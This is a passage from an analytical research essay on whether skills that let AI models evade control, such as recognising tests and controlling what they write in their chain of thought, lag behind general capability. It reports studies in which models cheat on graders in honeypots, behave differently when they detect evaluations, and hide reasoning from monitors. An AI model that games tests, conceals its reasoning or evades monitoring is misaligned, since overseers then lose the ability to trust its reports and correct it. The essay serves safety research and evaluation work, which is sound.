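Every column rises from each row to the next, so all three skills have a perfect rank correlation of 1 with the general score and with one another. Yet a model with a general score of 155 succeeds at the ordinary skill 73 per cent of the time and at the gradual evasive skill only 27 per cent of the time. The gradual skill lags by 20 points, the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on Epoch's index. To see a lag like this, researchers need to fit a curve to each skill and compare the general scores at which the skills reach the same success rate.

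The steep skill is harder to plan for because its success rate rises from 3.4 per cent at 155 to two in three just 12 points later. Someone who had tested models only up to 155 would have seen it go from 0.7 to 3.4 per cent and might reasonably have called it flat. Epoch AI finds that real benchmarks also differ in steepness, and that scores on the steep ones climb quickly after a small gain in general capability.

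How much room this leaves for control depends on how good a model must be to do the job and to evade the safeguards. If a model becomes useful when it succeeds at the ordinary skill 73 per cent of the time, U is 155. If safeguards fail when the evasive skill reaches the same rate, E is 175 for the gradual skill and about 168 for the steep one, so the steep skill would defeat the safeguards sooner even though it looked much weaker at 155. If a success rate of 10 per cent is already too dangerous, E is about 158 for the steep skill and 143 for the gradual one. The gradual skill then becomes dangerous before the model becomes useful, even though its midpoint is 20 points later than the ordinary skill's.

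### Too few independent models

A correlation estimated from only a few models is imprecise. For a Pearson correlation of 0.6, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.28 to 0.80 with 26 independent models. With eight, it runs from −0.18 to 0.92, so the true relationship could be almost absent or very strong. Ho and colleagues compared scores on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, with the length of tasks that models could complete. They found a very close fit (R² of 0.97), but warned that it rested on only about ten data points and that high correlations are much easier to get from so few.

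Even a long list of models may contain few independent ones, because developers build several models with similar data and training methods, and leaderboards often list one model several times at different settings. In *DecepEval*, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 deceived at similar rates although their capability scores differed. Counting them as independent would overstate the evidence about capability. *CogBattery* (2026), which tests 54 models from 23 families, addresses this by resampling whole families and by predicting the scores of a family that it has left out. Predicting a left-out family's scores is a more demanding test because a pattern has to hold for developers whose models were not used to find it.

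### The effect of release date

Newer models tend to be better at almost everything, so two skills could seem closely linked only because developers improved both over the same years. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) finds a rank correlation of 0.880 between capability and release date across 757 models. Epoch AI warns that a benchmark covering many years will correlate highly with others like it, since a model from 2019 and one from 2025 rank in the same order on almost any test.

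*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) shows how hard it can be to tell a trend with capability from a trend over time. It recalculated 15 correlations between models' behaviour and their capability, replacing its usual capability index with each of six other measures, one of which was release date. Fourteen kept the same sign under all six. The direction of those 14 trends therefore doesn't depend on the usual index, but release date alone gives the same direction.

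Researchers can use a partial correlation to estimate how closely two things are related once they allow for a third. Let r be the correlation between a skill and general capability, a the correlation between the skill and release date, and b the correlation between general capability and release date. The partial correlation is

(r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

This example uses a b of 0.88, in line with *The Price of Intelligence*, and a hypothetical r of 0.80. If a is 0.85, the partial correlation is only 0.21, so most of the apparent link between the skill and general capability could come from both rising over time. If a is 0.60, the partial correlation is 0.72, and most of the link remains.

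Zhu removed the trend over time from every benchmark and repeated the analysis. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. Removing the trend cut that factor's share of what the benchmarks have in common from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval for the drop ran from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so there may have been no drop.

Newer models have better data and training methods, as Zhu notes, so adjusting for release date can also remove some real progress. If general capability itself makes newer models more evasive, a low partial correlation would hide the link that matters for control. Comparing models released at about the same time may be better, although this leaves fewer models and a narrower range of ability.

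### Floors and ceilings

Tests cannot rank models that nearly all fail or nearly all succeed. In the invented example, a model at 150 succeeds at the steep skill 0.7 per cent of the time, so it has about an even chance of scoring zero on a test with 100 independent questions. A weaker model would probably score zero as well. The ranking would be mostly luck, and the measured correlation could be close to zero even though the true one is perfect. A skill that moves in lockstep with general capability, or lags it modestly, could then look separate from it. Models can also score near zero because the test failed to bring out what they can do.

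Floor effects also distort fitted curves. Ho and colleagues think they somewhat overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them and most of the data come from the flat lower part of the curve. The same error with an evasive skill would put the midpoint of its curve too high, so developers would expect a longer lag than the actual one.

At the other end, a skill that has reached its ceiling stops correlating with general capability among the strongest models. The curve that Engels and colleagues fitted to oversight games is flat at both ends for these reasons, so a study that covers only one part of the curve can't show the whole relationship.

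### Scores that measure more than one thing

Many safety scores reflect both a model's ability and its inclinations. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes this as a capability confound in studies that train a model further and then check whether it has become misaligned. If the new training makes the model forget the right answer, its mistakes may count as dishonesty even though its inclinations have not changed. The paper compared models trained on material meant to cause misalignment with matched models trained similarly on harmless material. Misbehaviour scores rose by an average of 0.261 in the first group and fell by 0.023 in the second, so lost ability could not explain most of the change.

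For control the opposite mistake is more dangerous, because stronger models that sabotage less often may be better behaved, not less skilled.

A single score can also mix two abilities. Ren and colleagues compared two measures of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy, while root mean squared calibration error had a correlation of only 0.201. The Brier score is the sum of two terms, and only one measures calibration error. The other shrinks as a model becomes highly accurate, so a more accurate model gets a better score even if its calibration is no better. Sabotage scores can mix abilities in a similar way. In the backdoor game, stronger models got better at making backdoors work but not at hiding them.

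One name can also cover several different skills. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared several measures of evaluation awareness across up to 37 open models, and only one of the 15 correlations between the measures was statistically significant. A curve for one measure may therefore not hold for the others.

### Correlated skills may still be separable

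Suppose that pupils who are good at French also tend to be good at German, in schools that teach both. A school could still drop German without harming its pupils' French. The correlation only describes schools that teach both languages, so it can't be used to predict what would happen if they stopped teaching one.

An Epoch AI post draws a similar distinction between two explanations for the general dimension in benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are independent, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The post slightly favours the contingent explanation, partly because developers invest so heavily in specialised training data, but does not present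 the evidence as strong.

In the deep world, anything that weakened an evasive skill would probably weaken the model's ordinary work too. In the contingent world, developers might be able to leave the skill out, and it might not develop at all unless something in training encouraged it. Even the correlation of −0.875 for hazardous biological knowledge can't show which world we are in, because it comes from comparing different models. To find out whether two skills can be separated, researchers have to weaken one of them in a particular model and measure the effect on the other.

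## Do more capable models recognise tests more often?

The arguments for a lag are weakest for evaluation awareness, so it should rise closely with general capability. Researchers use three measures of whether a model recognises a test, and these don't always agree, so the answer depends on the measure.

Suppose testers give a model access to a company's email and plant a message that tempts it to misuse a password. The model may process the message differently from ordinary email, which researchers can look for in its internal activations. It may write in its chain of thought that the scenario looks artificial. Or it may leave the password alone in the test but misuse one at a real company. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a model can write that a scenario looks like a test and then carry on as if it hadn't noticed.

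Recognising tests harms control when it changes how a model behaves, but researchers can rarely observe the model in real situations that match the tests. Most of the evidence is therefore about the model's internal signals and written remarks.

### Internal signals in open models

In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) looked for the internal signal of test recognition using linear probes, which are simple detectors built from a model's activations. They studied models that anyone can download, with between 0.27 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns).

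To make a probe, they used 203 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair suggesting a test and the other suggesting ordinary use. At every layer of the network they averaged the activations for the test prompts (m₁) and for the ordinary prompts (m₀). The probe is the direction from one average to the other, scaled to a length of 1:

v = (m₁ − m₀) / ‖m₁ − m₀‖

They then tried the probe on 400 different prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half labelled as tests and half as real use. If h₁, h₂, …, h_T are the activations for a prompt's T tokens, its score is

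s = (h₁·v + h₂·v + … + h_T·v) / T

AUROC, the usual measure of how well a probe separates the two kinds of prompt, is the chance that the probe scores a random prompt of one kind higher than a random prompt of the other. It is 0.5 for a useless probe and 1 for a perfect one. For each model, the team took the layer whose AUROC was furthest from 0.5 and recorded that distance.

Chaudhary and colleagues report that this distance follows a power law, so each doubling of a model's size multiplies the distance by the same factor. They suggest using the trend to forecast how aware larger models will be of being tested. The trend can't continue indefinitely, because the distance can't exceed 0.5.

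The trend is also based on few models. The paper gives a total of 15, but it lists only ten from the four families in its main analysis: five Gemma 3 models, two Phi-3, two Llama 3.1 and one GPT-OSS. The team left out a fifth family, Qwen 2.5, because its results looked anomalous and they suspected the models had seen test material in training. In the paper's appendix, the Qwen models do not become more aware as they get larger, so leaving them out made the trend look more regular.

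*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) applied the same method to 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5. Manek also asked each model directly whether each of the 400 prompts came from a test or from deployment, which random guessing would get right half the time.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Best probe's AUROC | Depth of best layer (1 = last) | Correct when asked |
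|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.711 | 0.33 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.791 | 0.96 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 | 0.792 | 0.97 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 | 0.690 | 0.56 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 | 0.754 | 0.02 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 | 0.730 | 0.03 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 0.756 | 0.89 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 | 0.660 | 0.98 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 | 0.586 | 0.30 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 | 0.873 | 0.38 | 50.8% |
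| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 0.694 | 0.43 | 51.5% |

In Gemma, the probe's AUROC and the models' accuracy when asked both fell as the models grew. In Qwen, accuracy tended to rise with size (rank correlation 0.60) while AUROC showed almost no trend (−0.09), but six models are too few to establish either correlation. With 400 prompts, the margin of error on an accuracy score is about five points each way, so several of these models' scores can't be distinguished from guessing. The drop in Qwen's AUROC between 3 and 7 billion parameters is probably too large to be chance.

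The probe that best separated tests from real use worked on the activations of a tiny Llama model. When asked to tell the two apart, the model did no better than chance, and it gave a usable answer to only 60 per cent of the prompts. A probe can therefore show that a model's activations contain information without showing that the model uses it.

Manek also checked whether contamination explained Qwen's results. None of the 11 models could complete the prompts from memory, and the prompts were less predictable than similar text for every model. Simple memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain the results, although the models may have been trained on a lot of general writing about AI testing.

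The best layer also shifted in Qwen and Gemma, from near the end of the network in most of the smaller models to much earlier in the largest ones. Manek tentatively suggests that larger models represent "this is a test" as a general property of a prompt before most of their reasoning begins. If so, making a test more intellectually demanding would do little to disguise it. But a network has done very little processing by its first few layers, so the signal there might only reflect the wording of the prompts.

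Chaudhary and colleagues compared models across families, which can reveal a broad tendency among larger models. But families differ in their data and training, and adding or dropping one can change the result. Manek compared sizes within a family, which holds much of the training constant and isolates the effect of size, but can't show the effect of a new training method.

Manek's results are good evidence against a universal power law, but much weaker evidence that test awareness is separate from general capability. Size is a rough stand-in for capability, and none of the models was larger than 32 billion parameters. Awareness may stay roughly flat among small models and rise only in larger ones.

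### Telling tests from real use when asked

Needham and colleagues (2025) tested stronger models in an early behavioural benchmark. According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, they collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, split evenly between tests and real use. Half were ordinary chats and half were agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools. Nine models and two human reviewers judged which transcripts were tests.

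Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall at recognising tests, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On agentic tasks it scored 0.95, compared with a human baseline of 0.996. Results were lower on chats, where the best models scored between 0.71 and 0.77 and people scored 0.81.

The models often relied on clumsy features of the tests, such as particular formatting or synthetic web pages. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes named the benchmark a task came from. Models could also often tell what a test was for. Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified the purpose 84 per cent of the time without being told that the transcript was a test, and nearly half the time when it had to answer in its own words.

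The researchers asked models outright whether they were being tested, so their benchmark comes close to measuring how well models can recognise tests. It doesn't show how often a model would consider the question unprompted. Asking can also reveal the test, and some models reasoned that such a question probably meant they were in one.

All nine models also labelled too many transcripts as tests. A model that labelled every transcript as a test would catch every test without being able to tell tests from real use. A high recognition rate in tests therefore means little without the false alarm rate in real use, which most reports about frontier models leave out.

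### What frontier models write during tests

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, counts how often a model mentions in its reasoning that it may be in a test. The forum post *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate Apollo had seen at the time. The model named both Apollo and METR, another organisation that evaluates AI systems, in its chain of thought. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo later found stated awareness of being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort.

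That figure alone can't establish a trend. A model that writes more has more chances to mention a test, so the rate may depend on how long it reasons as well as on how often it recognises one.

OpenAI compared several models on the same tests in a chart accompanying *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026. A Japanese news summary, HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの安全性測定方法を解説*, reports that newer and higher-end models were more aware of being tested on every evaluation in the chart. OpenAI says this is because more capable models are better at noticing inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data and obstacles that seem designed to test them. Newer models may therefore easily recognise a test environment as artificial even if it looked realistic to earlier ones.

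Chinese models show the same pattern. Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore, tested the leading ones. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that they went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 scored 60 per cent. This doesn't show that Kimi is more aware than Astra, because Neo Research and Apollo used different tests.

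Written remarks also miss cases where a model recognises a test but doesn't mention it. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* says that researchers who examined the internal workings of Anthropic's Mythos found it recognising tests and adjusting its behaviour without any sign of this in its reasoning. According to Kumari's summary in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic concedes in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and that current ways of measuring awareness are imperfect. A future model might mention being tested less often because the tests are better, because it is worse at recognising them, or because it has stopped mentioning what it notices.

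OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses terms that reflect this limit. It defines verbalised metagaming as reasoning, in the chain of thought, about how a grader or monitor will treat the model's work. Oversight gaming is the narrower case in which the model acts on that reasoning and so undermines the intended meaning of the test result. If the model reasons about its grader but still does the task honestly, that counts only as metagaming.

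### When recognition changes behaviour

Researchers had some evidence by 2025 that models behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI and Apollo trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to avoid covert actions, and the rate fell from about 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models often recognised the tests, and The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment* reports that this recognition lowered the rate of scheming. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the models recognised that they were being tested.

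Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, which amplified or weakened test awareness inside open models, notes that a model may comply more readily with harmful requests if it thinks nothing real is at stake.

The clearest comparison with real use is *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, by two OpenAI researchers, Hsu and Arnesen (2026). They studied long tasks in which a model comes across a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do, and compared six models' success in a safety test with their success in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the test, contrary to the usual assumption in arguments about test awareness that models will behave better when they know someone is watching.

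The study, as reported by the news site Infobae, compared a test of whether models respect warnings with real cases from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Models succeeded 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points less often in the test. They mentioned a test in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases and 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real ones. The lowest rate in the test was more than twice the highest rate in real use, so the models weren't just calling everything a test.

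The model's interpretation of what the test measured mattered more. Overall, 46.1 per cent of attempts succeeded. The rate was 61.3 per cent when the model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 per cent when it inferred that the test was about resisting prompt injection (malicious instructions planted in material that a model reads). A model that expects planted instructions may mistake a genuine warning for one and ignore it.

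Those figures alone could reflect how carefully each model reads, since a model that reads a task closely may be more likely both to infer its purpose and to respect the warning. Hsu and Arnesen therefore varied what they told the models. Telling them they were in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them the correct objective raised success substantially, and telling them an incorrect one lowered it.

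The intervention shows that beliefs about the objective can change test scores, but it doesn't show that they explain the whole gap. The test cases only roughly matched real ones, and they may be harder than ordinary work because OpenAI designs such tests to provoke known kinds of misbehaviour. Still, OpenAI found that models with better test scores tended to do better in real use, so the scores could help rank models even where they were inaccurate estimates of how often a model would fail.

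If more capable models get better at inferring what a test measures, their scores may improve while their behaviour in real use stays the same.

A small experiment on Anthropic's Fable 5.2 seems at first to contradict the OpenAI result. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) placed the model in a honeypot where it could cheat by taking a shortcut. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs. Adding a line to the prompt that identified the environment as a benchmark cut the rate to 7 per cent. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only slightly, from 57 to 53 per cent.

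However, the line also said that the benchmark measured agents' behaviour, which comes close to stating the objective. Fable 5.2 may have responded more to that hint than to being told it was in a test, which would fit Hsu and Arnesen's finding. The experiment also doesn't measure whether the model can recognise a test, because the prompt told it that it was in one.

peralice calls the work tentative. It took a couple of days, and the chart covers one environment and a wording chosen because it looked the most revealing. Other observations point the same way. Across a wider set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Opus 5.5. But it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, and peralice's impression was that it took advantage of weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 did. This is what one would expect of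 a model that avoids recognisable traps without being more honest in general, though one ordinary task is very little to go on.

According to peralice, Fable 5.2 seems to be the first model to cheat less when told about a test. If that holds up, models may start to recognise tests before they start to behave differently because of it. But in the 2025 result for o3 and o4-mini, recognising a test already affected their scheming, so the delay may depend on the kind of misbehaviour.

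Models' written remarks about being tested also don't reliably predict their behaviour. In *Eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts*, an independent researcher analysed 32,000 responses from six models. Framing a prompt as a test predicted changes in refusal rates better than mentions of a test in the models' reasoning did. This is only a correlation, but it is another reason not to treat a chain of thought that never mentions testing as evidence of natural behaviour.

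### Capability, training or unrealistic tests?

At least part of the rise seems to come from how developers train models. In his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research points out that stated awareness increased while Anthropic was training Opus 4.5. It ended near the level of Sonnet 4.5, although the training procedures differed. In the study of o3 and o4-mini, researchers removed examples that mentioned tests from an early stage of the training data, and awareness still rose during the short run that followed. A model's size doesn't change during training, and a short run is unlikely to add much general capability. Hobbhahn expects a similar increase at any developer that uses reinforcement learning on modern models.

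Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 Anthropic experiment in which Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model then cheated on tasks that looked like benchmarks but behaved normally elsewhere. It would also do harmful things it otherwise refused to do if the researchers said they would grade it and made a grader visible. The model had learned to behave differently when it saw signs of grading, which makes those signs useful for it to notice.

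Knowledge from training data probably also helps models recognise tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro named particular benchmarks and Muse Spark named particular testing organisations, which they could hardly have done if their training data hadn't mentioned them. As more people publish tests and discuss them online, later models will have more to learn from, even if they are no better at reasoning.

How often models recognise tests also depends on how realistic the tests are. Suppose recognition follows the logistic curve from the invented example, with a width of 10, and a model with a general score of 155 recognises a certain test half the time. A model scoring 165 would recognise it 73 per cent of the time. If developers made the test realistic enough to move the curve's midpoint to 165, the stronger model would recognise it only half the time. The measured rate would not have risen, even though the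 stronger model is better at spotting tests. Less realistic tests could likewise raise the measured rate with no change in the models.

OpenAI's chart compares models on the same evaluations, so less realistic tests can't explain the differences between models. Release date isn't the whole explanation either if higher-end models are also more aware than lower-end models in the same family. This is the best available evidence that recognition rises with general capability. However, it comes from one developer, and higher-end models may also receive more of the training that encourages awareness, so the effects of capability and training remain difficult to separate.

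The rapid rise among Chinese models fits either explanation, since their developers were improving both. Manek's results count against the idea that size alone is enough. Most likely, reinforcement learning rewards models for looking for signs of a test, and greater capability makes them better at finding them.

At least in programming, models' ability to recognise tests lags behind their general capability by too little to help control much, if it lags at all. The models that Hsu and Arnesen studied already did real work in Codex, and these models mentioned a test in more than half of the test cases. Any remaining safety margin depends on models misjudging what a test is for, or not acting on what they notice.

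Developers can try to widen that margin by making tests more realistic. OpenAI now takes anonymised records of real work and has different models continue from the same point, while a separate language model simulates the tools' responses. Inconsistencies in those responses can still reveal that it is a test. Simulators should also improve with general capability, so the recognition rate could stay level if they improve as quickly as the models being tested.

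## Can models control what they write in their chain of thought?

A model that recognises a test can reveal this by writing it in its chain of thought. To hide what it has noticed or plans to do, it needs some control over what it writes there. CoT controllability is how often a model can make its chain of thought follow an instruction about form or content while still solving the task. In March 2026 frontier models had very low controllability, and the trends suggested that further training would reduce it, but six months later OpenAI released a model with high controllability.

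### The CoT-Control tests

*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* introduced CoT-Control, a suite of 14,076 tasks that Chen, McCarthy and colleagues built with OpenAI. Each task pairs a problem from an established benchmark with one instruction about the reasoning. Some instructions forbid something, such as using the word "chromosome" while working through a genetics problem. Others require an addition, such as a given word in every sentence, or a style, such as writing only in lower case. A model's score is the share of its chains of thought that follow the instruction.

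In OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, 13 models scored between 0.1 and 15.4 per cent on controlling what they wrote in their chain of thought. The models understood the instructions, and often wrote that they were breaking a rule while continuing to break it.

Models were much better at obeying instructions about their final answers than about their reasoning. In their March summary, Chen and colleagues reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 controlled its answers 61.9 per cent of the time and its reasoning only 2.7 per cent. The later conference version of *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* gives 5 per cent for its reasoning on instructions like the one about chromosomes. The March figure has no such restriction, so the two may cover different sets of instructions, but both are far below the figure for answers.

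That gap is some evidence against the shared-ingredients argument. Models could already follow instructions in general, and developers had worked hard on this because customers want it, but the ability barely carried over to the chain of thought. The missing-incentive argument fits the gap better, because a user who only wants a good answer has no reason to care whether the reasoning was in lower case.

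Chen and colleagues also tested whether models would score higher when given a reason to try. Telling a model that someone was monitoring or evaluating it raised its score by up to four percentage points. An automated search for better prompts raised scores on the instructions used in the search, but the gains transferred poorly to new kinds of instruction.

### Why control seemed to fall as models improved

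The study found that larger models had more control over their chain of thought. This held in two families of open-weight models, although the gains shrank at larger sizes. But models had less control when they reasoned for longer and as they went through reinforcement learning. The control score of OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, a small open model, fell more than tenfold during training. Chen and colleagues confirmed that reasoning training reduced control in four model families.

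Developers use all three methods to make models more capable. If most of a new model's improvement came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, it could be better than its predecessor at mathematics but worse at controlling its chain of thought. That would be even better for AI control than separation, because ordinary progress would weaken a skill that models could use to evade monitoring.

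Similarly, *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, by Fu, Li and colleagues, found that reasoning-oriented training often made models worse at following instructions on mathematics problems, especially when they wrote at length. Among the Claude models in CoT-Control, the later, more capable ones had less control over their chain of thought than the earlier ones. One of the CoT-Control researchers, replying to a comment, hypothesized that the later models had more reinforcement learning and that Anthropic might have put some training pressure on the reasoning of earlier models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

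OpenAI began publishing controllability scores with its next release, GPT-5.4 Thinking. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that the model controlled 0.3 per cent of its 10,000-character chains of thought, compared with 0.2 per cent for GPT-5.2 Thinking. OpenAI concluded that the model's better reasoning had probably not come with a greater ability to obfuscate it.

OpenAI said in March that it did not know why control was low or whether it would stay low, and it described the test as a way to get early warning of a change. The trends, however, implied that control would stay low. If reinforcement learning reduces control, then a model with much more reinforcement learning should have very little control.

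One March result already didn't fit the pattern. GPT-5.1 had more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5. Chen and colleagues relay a suggestion that GPT-5.1, in learning to adapt how long it thinks to the problem, may have learned something more general about managing its own reasoning.

### The rise from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra

The first warning sign that models may be gaining control over their chain of thought appeared in the system card for GPT-5.6, which was out by late June. For chains of about 5,000 tokens, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol followed instructions about how to write them 1.3 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.7 per cent for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The smaller GPT-5.6 Terra complied about as rarely as earlier models. OpenAI said it was investigating the cause of the increase.

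A score of 1.3 per cent seems low. About ten weeks later, the GPT-6 Astra system card reported results on much shorter chains of thought, where the same two models had very different scores and Astra scored far higher than both. OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol, a weaker model of the same generation, on 22 September.

| Model | Chains of 10,000 characters | Chains of about 5,000 tokens | Chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens |
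|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.2% | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.3% | 0.7% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 1.3% | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | – | – | 23.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 60.9% |

The scores are comparable only within a column, because the columns come from different system cards and OpenAI changed which instructions and problems it included. Even so, the long chains seem to have hidden much of what was happening, because nearly every model fails on them.

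Astra led on all three question sets and all eight types of instruction that OpenAI reported. In its own test, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra followed the constraint in 93 per cent of samples and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48 per cent. Those rates are higher than OpenAI's, which might be expected from a different test, but they also show a large rise from Sol to Astra. The institute found that control still weakened considerably over longer reasoning.

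Release date could explain part of the trend, but less of it among models of the same generation. GPT-6 Sol's score appeared less than three weeks after Astra's, yet Astra had more than twice as much control over its chain of thought. Astra is also much more capable. For example, on a test of breaking out of restricted software environments, it succeeded on 10 of 22 targets, while GPT-6 Sol succeeded on one. Between Sol and Terra, a generation earlier, the more capable model also had more control. These comparisons suggest that control now rises with general capability, at least among OpenAI's models.

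Capability doesn't fully explain how well models control their chain of thought, though. GPT-6 Sol had somewhat more control than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI saw no clear improvement in its cyber skills, and it was slightly worse at debugging research code. The newer generation's training may have increased control without making the model more capable.

This history looks most like a lag followed by a fast rise. GPT-5.4 Thinking could operate a computer and work in large programming projects but had almost no control over its reasoning. So for a while, developers had useful models that couldn't easily manipulate their chains of thought. That period may have ended within two releases, though we can't tell from the scores whether other developers' models have changed in the same way.

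### Why the length of the reasoning matters

OpenAI compares chains of similar length because a longer chain gives a model more chances to slip. Suppose a model obeys an instruction in 99 per cent of its sentences, and whether it slips in one sentence has no effect on the next. The chance that a chain of n sentences complies throughout is then

P(whole chain complies) = 0.99ⁿ

If a model has a 99 per cent chance of following an instruction in each sentence, independently of the others, its chance of following it throughout a chain of thought is 90 per cent for 10 sentences, 61 per cent for 50 and 13 per cent for 200. Two equally reliable models could therefore get very different scores because one writes less. At medium reasoning effort, Astra writes substantially shorter chains than GPT-5.6 Sol, so a comparison that ignored length would have exaggerated Astra's lead.

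The same arithmetic can make gradual progress look like a leap. If a chain of 1,000 tokens has about 40 sentences, a score of 1.7 per cent means that GPT-5.5 slips in 9.7 per cent of its sentences, compared with 4.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.2 per cent for Astra. Slips become rarer with each model, while the score jumps from 1.7 per cent to more than half.

However, real slips are not independent. Under the assumptions above, GPT-5.6 Sol should comply in only about 0.01 per cent of 5,000-token chains, but OpenAI found that it complied in 1.3 per cent. Some instructions are probably much easier to follow than others, or easier to follow on some problems. Astra may therefore have improved partly by learning to follow kinds of instruction that earlier models almost always failed to follow, as well as by slipping less often.

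Matching by length also introduces a bias, because the length of the reasoning depends on the model as well as the problem. Astra writes less, so a problem that takes it 1,000 tokens may be harder than one that takes GPT-5.5 the same number. GPT-5.5 also uses many of its tokens on whether and how to obey the instruction. Chen and colleagues found that models have less control on harder problems, so the real difference between the two models could be even larger than the scores suggest.

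### Possible causes

OpenAI does not know why Astra's control rose. It reports that, unlike in previous models, control increased especially during reinforcement learning. This timing is surprising, since OLMo had lost most of its control at that stage.

OpenAI thinks two obvious explanations for the rise are unlikely. It is fairly confident that there was no significant direct grading of Astra's chain of thought. Such grading might have taught the model to shape its text for a reader. OpenAI is also quite confident that the rise did not come from changes to the model's architecture. Forkast reports that Astra uses a design called recurrent depth and that its internal traces are less legible than those of its predecessor, but OpenAI's statement covers any architectural change. Outsiders cannot check either claim.

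OpenAI found that control rose with the ability to reason without a chain of thought. A plausible reason is that when a model can work out an answer internally, it doesn't need the written text to reach that answer, so the text can follow almost any instruction. As this ability grows, models would be able to do this on more problems. This explanation fits the March study, in which models had less control over their reasoning when they needed it to reach the right answer, and Claude models had slightly more control on easy problems.

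One of OpenAI's examples fits this explanation well. Three models were asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about something else. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol named a possible answer in their reasoning. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk in its reasoning and still answered correctly, presumably because recalling a name takes little or no written reasoning.

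When OpenAI asked for a physics calculation in alternating upper and lower case, GPT-5.5 mostly discussed the instruction and broke it. Astra wrote out the calculation in the required form and got the right answer. Astra controlled how its visible reasoning looked while using it to solve the problem, so no-CoT ability can't be the only cause of this control. The two abilities could also be correlated because both improve with general capability, or because the same training improves both.

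Another possibility is that skills learned for the final answer have begun to carry over into the reasoning. Developers reward models for following instructions in their answers, and a model that treats its reasoning and its answer as the same kind of text might follow instructions in both. OpenAI's denial concerns direct grading, so it does not rule this out. Adaptive thinking, which may have helped GPT-5.1, could also be a cause, since Astra's reasoning has become so much shorter, but nobody has tested that link in either model.

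Differences in size and training may help explain the contrast with OLMo. OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math is a small model trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, while developers train frontier models on a far wider range of tasks. More reinforcement learning may raise or lower a model's control over its chain of thought, depending on what the training rewards. To test this, researchers would need to train matched models that differ in one type of reward and track their control throughout training.

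OpenAI is trying to find out whether it can reverse the increase in models' control over their chain of thought in future training runs. If it can do so without making the models less useful, this control can be separated from general capability, even though the two have recently risen together.

### Does obeying an instruction predict concealment?

CoT-Control tests whether a model follows instructions about what to write in its chain of thought, whereas a misaligned model would have to decide for itself what to hide. Chen and colleagues chose this approach because current models seem to have little reason to hide anything, so the models might fail a direct test of concealment only because they lack a motive. They argue that failure on such simple tasks is still informative, because a model that can't avoid one word is unlikely to keep a whole plan out of its reasoning.

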